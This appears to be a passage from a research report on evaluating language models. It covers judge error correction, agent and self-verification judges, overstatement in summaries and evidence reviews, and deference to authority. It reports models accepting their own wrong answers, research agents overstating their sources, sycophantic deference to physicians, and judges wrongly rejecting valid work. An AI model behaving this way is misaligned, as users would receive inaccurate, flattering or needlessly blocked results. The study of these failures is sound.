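Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs (its TPR) and rejects 25% of invalid ones (its TNR), and it calls 94% of a new model's outputs valid. The corrected share of valid outputs is (0.94 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), which is 0.19 ÷ 0.21, or about 90%. The new model therefore gets about 10% of its outputs wrong, instead of the 6% implied by the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper.

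The formula is unstable when the judge is poor. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the observed share almost five times larger. If the judge's TPR were 95% instead of 96%, the corrected share would be 95% instead of 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an example. Its judge checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue, and for one catalogue the researchers had only three labelled titles that were not in it. Three of the four corrected shares came out below zero.

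An accurate judge avoids most of this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of similar pairs of review comments and 97% of dissimilar ones. These rates give a divisor of 0.84, so an error of one point in the observed share would become an error of only 1.2 points in the corrected share.

Jain and colleagues extended the method to all their judges at once. Fourteen judges and fourteen sets of feedback give 196 observed shares. From these, they estimated the quality of each model's feedback and each judge's TPR and TNR, 42 unknowns in all. They looked for the values that best reproduced the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the values in the human labels. The penalty was heaviest for the TNR.

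Without human labels, this regression was off by up to 15.8 points, because a high share of "valid" verdicts can result from either good feedback or lenient judges. With labels for one model, it matched the best veto, and with labels for five models, its error fell to 1.2 points.

That last figure, 1.2 points, is less impressive than it looks. It is the average error of only six predictions, because only six models had labels and each was predicted from the other five. The models were also very similar, with valid shares between 86.5% and 95.4%, so guessing that each one matches the average of the other five, without using a judge, would be off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error.

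The method also assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for the new model as for the labelled ones. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say the rates could vary with the type of error or the model that made it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets the rates differ between groups of outputs. Tests of judges on AI agents show why this may be necessary.

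### Judging agents that use websites, computers and robots

Andrade and colleagues had models judge about 1,300 attempts by agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. The web agent succeeded 47% of the time and the desktop agent 22%. Each judge saw the agent's actions and screenshots and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as acceptance. The correct verdicts came from scripts with access to the actual state of the website or computer. After the researchers fixed errors in them, the web scripts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a separate set of attempts.

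Andrade and colleagues summarised the direction of the errors with two measures. Each attempt scores +1 if the judge wrongly accepts it, −1 if the judge wrongly rejects it and 0 if the judge is right. Bias is the average of these scores:

bias = a − b

where a is the share of all attempts that the judge wrongly accepts and b is the share that it wrongly rejects. Skew measures how lopsided the errors are. The paper defines it using the distances between every pair of scores, but for verdicts of this kind it simplifies to:

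skew = (a − b)² ÷ (a + b − 2ab)

A judge that wrongly accepts 30 of 100 attempts and wrongly rejects 5 has a bias of 0.25 and a skew of about 0.20. A judge that makes 15 errors of each kind is wrong nearly as often but scores zero on both measures, so neither measure can replace the TPR and TNR.

Every judge had a positive bias. Failure detection ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 78% for GPT-5. Four of the fourteen judges in the paper's main results scored below 50%, although the paper describes detection as being "as low as 50%". Andrade and colleagues then looked at what made a difference, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

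Removing the "partial success" option from the rating scale cut the share of failures caught on web tasks from 47% to 36%. The middle option gives the model a rating for doubtful attempts. Scales with more than three levels were no better, and models rarely chose "uncertain" when it was offered. Asking for a confidence score didn't help much either, because 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the range. Recalibrating the scores raised failure detection only from 37% to 40%.

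Turning on the model's built-in reasoning raised failure detection to 55% on web tasks and from 63% to 73% on desktop tasks. But the largest Qwen3 model improved only from 51% to 53% across both kinds of task. Taking the most common of eight answers made almost no difference.

Two Gemini models caught a smaller share of failures when they judged a stronger web agent, probably because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of agents built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. A preference for its own work can't fully explain this drop, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also caught only 28% of the stronger agent's failures, compared with 42% of the GPT-4o agent's.

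The correction for a judge's errors fails in this situation. By its published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass about 70% of the stronger agent's attempts, although only 47% succeeded. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the Gemini 2.0 agent gives 71%, which is no improvement. Anyone who evaluates a new model using labels on older, weaker models' work runs the same risk.

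### Describing success before judging

Andrade and colleagues' own remedy is self-grounded verification, which splits the judgement into two requests:

1. The model sees the task and the opening screen, but not what the agent did. It describes how people typically complete such a task.
2. In a new request, the model gets that description together with the full record of the attempt, and gives its verdict.

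In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put a product in the basket without comparing prices and then stopped. The ordinary judges passed this attempt, but the judge that could refer to its own description detected the missing price comparison.

The model needs to write the description and the verdict in separate requests. Doing so raised failure detection on web tasks from 47% to 71%, while a single request raised it only to 49%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that a model that can already see the attempt writes a description to fit it. Giving the judge a web search tool instead didn't help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave more consistent verdicts when they wrote their marking criteria before comparing answers, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

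This table shows the effect on six of the judges, over web and desktop tasks together.

| Judge | Failures caught: before | Failures caught: after | Successes accepted: before | Successes accepted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
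| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The method makes judges stricter, so they also reject more successes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on web tasks, the share of successes accepted fell from 90% to 84%. In 100 attempts, it would wrongly accept about 15 failures instead of 28, and wrongly reject about 8 successes instead of 5. That is a good trade in most settings. Some of the extra rejections are defensible, because the scripts pass an agent that buys the first product it finds if that product happens to be the cheapest.

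Andrade and colleagues also let the stricter judge send feedback to the agent during the task. This raised the web agent's success rate from 45% to 54%. With feedback from an ordinary judge, it was 46%. The stricter judge wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of these, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. In one such case, either of two US states was an acceptable answer, but the judge required the cheapest option across both, and the agent ran out of steps looking for it.

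The robot results are weaker evidence. In 50 attempts per condition, a simulated robot completed both parts of a task 12 times (24%) without a judge, 8 times (16%) with an ordinary judge and 16 times (32%) with self-grounded verification. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Models checking their own answers about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six small open models judge their own answers. The models first answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In a fresh conversation, each model then received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

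On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The false positive rate was higher than the false negative rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. A model's acceptance of an answer was also very weak evidence that the answer was right. The paper's main results table implies that the models accepted about 84% of their correct answers and 73% of their wrong ones (slightly above the 71% average). About 41% of the original answers were correct, and the share among accepted answers would be only about 45%.

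Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. You can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But to check whether a scan shows a fracture, a model has to look for the fracture again, and it may miss it for the same reason as before. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the question again, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases.

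Models were also particularly bad at catching their own errors. Each model judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. This is another reason a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model's outputs to another's.

The models may simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a follow-up test, that preference was on average about 7 points stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones. One model, Gemma 4, had a 26-point difference, which accounts for more than half of that average, so this part of the finding is less secure.

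Jin and colleagues also tried self-grounded verification and their own method, MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers the model has accepted. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. It answers only that question in a fresh request. Then, without knowing which of the two answers came first, the model decides which one the resulting observation supports. It withdraws its acceptance unless it picks the first answer.

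The table gives average rates worked out from the published results, with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) that they imply.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 73% | 84% | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Self-grounded verification | 59% | 74% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Both methods mostly made the models stricter. Self-grounded verification hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. MirageCheck improved it somewhat, but with it the models rejected 38% of the correct answers. The contrast with the agent results makes sense, because describing how to buy the cheapest product gives a judge a useful standard, while describing what a fracture looks like doesn't help a model that can't detect the fracture in the image.

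False acceptances do more harm when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers. Over five rounds of revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. All six models are small, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the leading models of late 2026.

### Are stronger judges stricter?

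In tests by Andrade and colleagues, more capable models generally caught more failures. They weren't necessarily stricter, since a better judge can catch more failures while applying the same standard. Evidence from 2026 on strictness is mixed.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had twelve models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Models whose own answers scored well tended to give lower scores, with a correlation of −0.685. But with only twelve models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Excluding self-ratings from the averages also creates a little of the correlation, because the best model is then scoring only weaker models' answers. Margalit and colleagues don't treat the correlation as evidence that stronger models are harsher.

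*CyclicJudge* (2026) found no such pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was both the highest-rated model and the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, but it was one of the harshest judges on another benchmark, MindEval. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts. Four were too lenient. The fifth, GPT-5.4, came closest to the experts but was about one point too strict.

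The wording of the prompt may matter more than the model's strength. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. On ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in model disagreed 36.5% of the time. More reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, unlike in the agent tests.

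As Yang and colleagues point out, a model's score can therefore change just because someone replaced the judge. A developer who changes the judge or its prompt needs to measure both error rates again, and the TNR takes more labelling to measure. If 7.6% of outputs are invalid, as in the programming study, a random sample of 100 will contain about eight invalid ones, far too few to estimate what share of them the judge catches. Finding 100 invalid outputs would mean labelling about 1,300 outputs.

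## Checking summaries and evidence reviews for conclusions that are too strong

A model can over-endorse a study's findings without giving a verdict on them, by stating them too strongly in a summary. Readers who never see the original wording can't notice the change.

Suppose a study concludes: "Among 240 pupils at six schools in one city, those who ate free school breakfasts missed fewer days over one term than those who did not, although many attendance records were missing." A summary can overstate this conclusion in several ways.

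| Change | Summary |
|---|---|
| Dropping the qualifiers | Pupils who ate free school breakfasts missed fewer days of school. |
| Turning a past result into a general truth | Pupils who eat free school breakfasts miss fewer days of school. |
| Turning a finding into a recommendation | Schools should offer free breakfasts to reduce absence. |
| Treating a weak study as settled | Research has established that pupils who ate free school breakfasts missed fewer days. |

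All four sentences sound reasonable, so the overstatement is easy to miss. The recommendation goes furthest beyond the study because it assumes the breakfasts caused the better attendance and are worth their cost.

### How often summaries are broader than the original

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. These were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Coders marked a text as "generalised" if its account of the results contained at least one of these:

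- a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation

They marked every other text as "restricted". The main measure is then:

overgeneralisation = share of summaries marked generalised − share of originals marked generalised

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of these 100 abstracts were generalised, so its overgeneralisation was 45% (65% minus 20%). The table gives this figure for four of the newer models under three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

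| | Simple | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from the first three models. Almost all their errors involved adding a general conclusion. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o added one to 48 summaries and removed one from only 3.

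The figures don't measure how many summaries would mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and didn't judge whether the evidence justified a broader conclusion. The measure is also very sensitive to tense. For the older models, the number of summaries that introduced a general conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt that the paper breaks down. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so a very small change can count. In one example, the abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and DeepSeek wrote "is associated".

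In a more serious example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the 26-week period and added a claim of safety, which isn't in the trial's conclusion as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it.

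#### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that a summary was more general than its article were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

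The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of human summaries contained a general conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is a big difference but less than twice the human rate. The human summaries came from Journal Watch, where specialists write for other specialists, and university press offices might do worse.

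#### Why asking for accuracy didn't help

Overall, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a general conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might backfire the way telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this explanation.

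Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, and it was vague. A model could follow it exactly and still change "was" to "is", because few people would call that an inaccuracy. An instruction to keep the study's population, time period and tense might work better. They recommend that developers enforce the past tense, but they didn't test that either. They did find that lowering the temperature (which controls how random the output is) from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

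### Do plain-language summaries have to overstate?

One objection is that a summary for the public has to leave things out. Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023), in *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, interviewed 16 experts on systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on a question. Several thought that models could help write plain-language versions, although the experts also worried about strong conclusions without evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements can make science easier to follow, and that the public wants to know what a result means now for people outside the study.

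But a summary can use simple words without making a stronger claim. For the dulaglutide trial, a model could write: "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes had better blood sugar control on dulaglutide than on a placebo." This is about as easy to read as Llama's version. A summary can safely drop details that wouldn't change what the reader does, such as the exact doses. The length of the trial is worth keeping, because someone might take the drug for years.

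The objection is stronger when a broad statement is true. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a generic, but many large trials support it, and adding the details of one trial would make it less informative. That support comes from the other trials, though, so an official who asks what one paper shows should get an answer about that paper.

### How people and models rate general statements

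How misleading a generic is depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also ran 50 trials each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

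This table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from laypeople's.

| | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The researchers were more cautious than laypeople, and the models were less cautious than either. Changing a claim to the past tense also affected the models' ratings of breadth less than laypeople's, while psychologists and biomedical researchers reacted to it more strongly. A model that treats "was" and "is" as nearly equivalent may not preserve the difference in a summary. Peters and colleagues also suggest that models may overuse generics because they rate them as too credible.

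The models' higher ratings may be correct. The researchers point out that DeepSeek often justified a rating by citing related findings or an established consensus, and that a model has access to more of the literature than most people do. One of the 18 statements, that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, deserves a high rating. The study shows that models are more accepting than experts, but it had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show how much of the difference is over-endorsement. Published research overrepresents positive results, so a model that relies on it may be too confident.

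Peters and colleagues also asked people and models how to report a statistically significant, medium-sized result. Among people who chose an option, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often because that wording sounded confident and direct. DeepSeek chose it only 4% of the time, even though it rated generics as broader than ChatGPT-5 did. So a model's ratings don't reliably predict how it would write.

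### Drawing conclusions from several studies

Officials often need an answer based on several studies that differ in quality. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions based on the findings of 100 medical reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for its rigour. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model reads the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and answers "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

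The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often gave "no difference" instead. The distinction matters for policy because "no difference" is a finding, whereas "uncertain effect" means that the studies can't settle the question.

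One question was whether the rate of infection changed when pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school could attend with daily tests instead of isolating for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and the other models were wrong too. DeepSeek also based its answer on infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections. A minister who read its answer might conclude that daily testing was as safe as isolation, which the reviewers did not find.

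In another question that every model missed, a trial tested methylphenidate for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, because fatigue fell by a statistically significant amount with the drug but not with the placebo. That doesn't establish a difference between the two groups, and the reviewers found none. DeepSeek also made the opposite mistake when two studies of surgical drains seemed to conflict. It answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no difference.

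#### Are the models too trusting of weak studies?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. The models were less accurate when the reviewers had less confidence in the evidence. This result partly overlaps with the finding about "uncertain effect", because reviewers tend to give that answer when the evidence is poor.

The paper also reports that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the individual studies agreed with the review, but 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed by giving that study alone to DeepSeek V3 and checking whether the model's answer matched the review. If a question has only one study, "agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 got the question right.

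Two features of the test may also make the models look worse than they are. The basic prompt listed the five answers without explaining the difference between "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, so the models often had to work from abstracts, which may not report the flaws that worried the reviewers. Neither feature explains the school example, where the whole article was available but the model ignored the missing data.

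Telling the models to be careful didn't solve the problem. A longer prompt had them act as Cochrane reviewers and record each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. The weakest models improved, but accuracy still depended on the quality of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

### When the evidence itself is absurd

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, 2026) used MedEvidence to test how far models would follow a source. They took 203 questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment in both the questions and the studies with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A model might then read a trial reporting that mustard gas or a bowling ball helped patients.

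When given trial results for a false treatment, nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the treatment were real. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, replacing a real treatment with a false one raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. One model suggested that the "SIM card" used as a treatment might be a flat, absorbable material. The models expressed uncertainty more often without the studies, so they had some relevant knowledge but did not use it when given trial results.

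This is not over-endorsement in the sense used for claim verification, because a model asked whether a text supports a claim should answer "yes" if it does, even when the text is absurd. Accepting a made-up word is also reasonable, since it could be the name of a new drug. Mo and colleagues don't say exactly where models should stop following the source. But someone who asks for advice wants to know whether the treatment works, and they should trust a source less if it recommends mustard gas.

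The study also tested giving the answering model, along with the studies, a warning from a separate model that flagged implausible evidence. The warning raised uncertainty only slightly in the two small models tested. Comparing a summary with its source can't be the only check, because a faithful summary of a fabricated or badly flawed study will pass.

### Are newer models better?

The two largest tests above used models from 2025 or earlier. Results from autumn 2026 show that overstatement is still common, but they come from different tasks, so we can't use them to tell whether the earlier rates have risen or fallen.

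Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They define "smoothing" as drawing conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents allow. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, while a sceptical agent looked for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or more as severe.

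This table gives the results on the benchmark with the most reports.

| | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The sceptical agent is useful because a conclusion can have real support and still be misleading. One report concluded that one approach to generating images looked more promising than a rival. A cited paper reported that people preferred images from the first approach, but the rival scored higher on another measure in the same paper's results table. A check for supporting evidence alone would have passed the conclusion.

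The exact percentages deserve some caution, because an agent told to find objections will usually find some. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that systems overstate partly because they don't read their sources fully, noting that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was among the systems that overstated least, so incomplete reading can't explain most of the difference between systems.

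Even the strongest models overstate how fully individual papers answer a research question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given question. For 40 of the questions, which came from newly accepted papers, the right answer was no. The systems often described an earlier paper as answering the question, or as differing from it in only one important part. An independent check found 34 of 43 such descriptions wrong. When asked separately to compare each paper with the question, the models rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions.

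The same thing happened on a larger set of questions that Zyskind adapted from published papers. In separate checks, Astra and two other models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%). The models could make the comparison but often didn't when writing an ordinary answer.

That is more encouraging than the results on medical images, probably because these models had the text of the paper to check against.

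### Why a real quotation isn't enough

Requiring a model to quote its source does not ensure that the quotation fully supports the model's claim. In the study of clinical guidelines by Zhang and colleagues, eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine word-for-word quotation to more than 90% of their claims. But the share of all claims with a quotation that fully supported them ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78% for GPT-5 mini.

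Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. That starting date may well be right, but the model's quotation recommended discussing aspirin without giving a starting date.

Actual overstatement was much rarer. The published counts for all fourteen models add up to 420 cases among 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation, or about 6%. In 293 cases, the claim made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the guideline, for instance by turning "should" into "must". In 115 it widened the group of patients, and in 12 it turned an association into a cause. The last number may be low because guidelines consist mainly of recommendations and contain few associations. The classification is also uncertain, since a different model judge found 22 cases of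 inflated strength in Opus 5's answers, compared with 40 in the main analysis.

### A procedure for comparing the strength of claims

These results suggest checking each conclusion separately from writing it:

1. Split the summary into single claims. "Free breakfasts cut absence, so schools should offer them" contains two.
2. Find the sentence in the source that best supports each claim and copy it exactly. A simple program can confirm that the quotation is genuine. If no sentence supports the claim, mark it as unsupported.
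3. Compare the claim with that sentence on scope, certainty, causal language and recommendation.
4. Search the rest of the source, and any other sources cited, for results or limitations that count against the claim.
5. Judge the study itself, including its size, its missing data and whether the result is plausible.

The source sentence should come from the results where possible, as should the labels in a test, because researchers overstate their own work too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers generalize from a finding about particular models to a claim about AI as a whole.

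Here is the comparison for the imaginary breakfast study.

| | Source | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 240 pupils at six schools in one city, over one term | Schools in general | Broader |
| Certainty | Many attendance records were missing | No caveat | More certain |
| Causal language | Pupils who ate the breakfasts missed fewer days | The breakfasts "cut absence" | A difference becomes an effect |
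| Recommendation | None | Schools "should offer them" | Added |

A corrected version might read, "At six schools in one city, pupils who ate free breakfasts missed fewer days over one term, but many records were missing and the study doesn't show that the breakfasts were the reason."

Recording the four comparisons separately is important because a summary can be too strong in one respect and too weak in another. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial in which patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective. This is more tentative than the original, but it omits that the patients had osteoarthritis and that the result covers 90 days.

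Some cases will still require judgement. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for preventing further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, in effect, that doctors "should" consider it. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as turning a description into a recommendation, but the original was already close to one. A practical test is whether the change could lead the reader to a different decision. By that test, presenting an association as a cause matters, while changing "was associated" to "is associated" is usually minor.

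Zyskind's results suggest that a model can do much of this checking if it receives the claim and the source in a new request. People should still check a sample, especially for certainty, because *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that model judges notice more reliably when a claim has been made broader than when it has been made more certain. The sample should include both claims the model passed and claims it flagged. It should also include some faithful summaries, because a model that flags every sentence would catch every overstatement without distinguishing it from an accurate claim.

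## Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A false positive rate shows how often a model accepts claims it shouldn't, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a model accepts a claim because an expert made it, an official can leave out the expert's name. That won't help if the model mistakes associations for effects.

A tester can check a possible cause by changing one thing about the question, keeping the claims and their labels the same, and seeing whether the model accepts more claims. The earlier tests for a habit of saying "yes" used this method, which also suits three other common explanations.

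| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The rank of the person endorsing the claim | The model accepts more unsupported claims as the rank rises |
| Plausibility | How likely or polished the claim sounds | The model accepts more unsupported claims when they sound better |
| Approval | The answer the user seems to want, and whether the model has had training on human preferences | Acceptance follows the user's wishes, and does so more after that training |

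Each test needs supported claims as well as bad ones. If a change makes the model accept more of both, it has lowered the model's threshold for accepting claims. If only acceptance of bad claims rises, the change has made them harder for the model to spot.

### Deference to experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question had nine versions. One was plain, four added a line in which somebody endorsed the right answer, and four added a line endorsing a wrong one. The added lines, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", gave no reasons, so that only the endorser's rank changed.

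This table gives the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model got 54.3% right.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

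The physician's opinion changed the model's accuracy about as much when it was wrong (down 36 points) as when it was right (up 38). The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong. By contrast, a right answer from a first-year student made the model 13 points less accurate, although the paper's text describes this effect as near zero.

Following a physician can make the model more accurate. If the physicians were right 90% of the time, the model would, by these figures, be right about 85% of the time, far more often than on its own. But it would be poor at checking experts' claims. Someone who asks a model to review an expert's claim wants to know if the expert is wrong, and when the physicians were wrong, the model found the right answer less than a fifth of the time.

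Other models show a similar pattern. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 69.5% to 31.6% and Gemma 2 9B from 62.3% to 39.8%, but Qwen 2.5 14B fell only from 52.3% to 46.0%. Qwen's accuracy rose by 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and by only 6 when the student endorsed the right one. Adding a line to the prompt seems to have changed how Qwen answered, whatever the line said. The plain version is therefore a poor baseline for Qwen, though the comparison between ranks is still fair. A better baseline would include a line of similar length that endorses nothing.

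Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their experiment can't show whether reasoning helps. They read the models' probabilities for the answer letters without letting the models write anything, so the reasoning models couldn't reason first. One of these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, answered only 25.7% of the plain MedQA questions correctly, which is close to guessing. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning gave some protection, mostly when the model's original answer was correct. Appeals to authority still swayed the models more than the other cues in that study.

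All eleven models were small, and none had a source text to check. To test claim verification, a tester should show the model the endorsement together with the claim and the abstract. A model may defer to a physician about a diagnosis it can't work out, but reject the same physician's misreading of a paragraph it can read.

#### When the endorser lowers the score

An endorsement can also count against a proposal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100: a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the foreign power named as supporting the policy changed in the wording.

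| Average score | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

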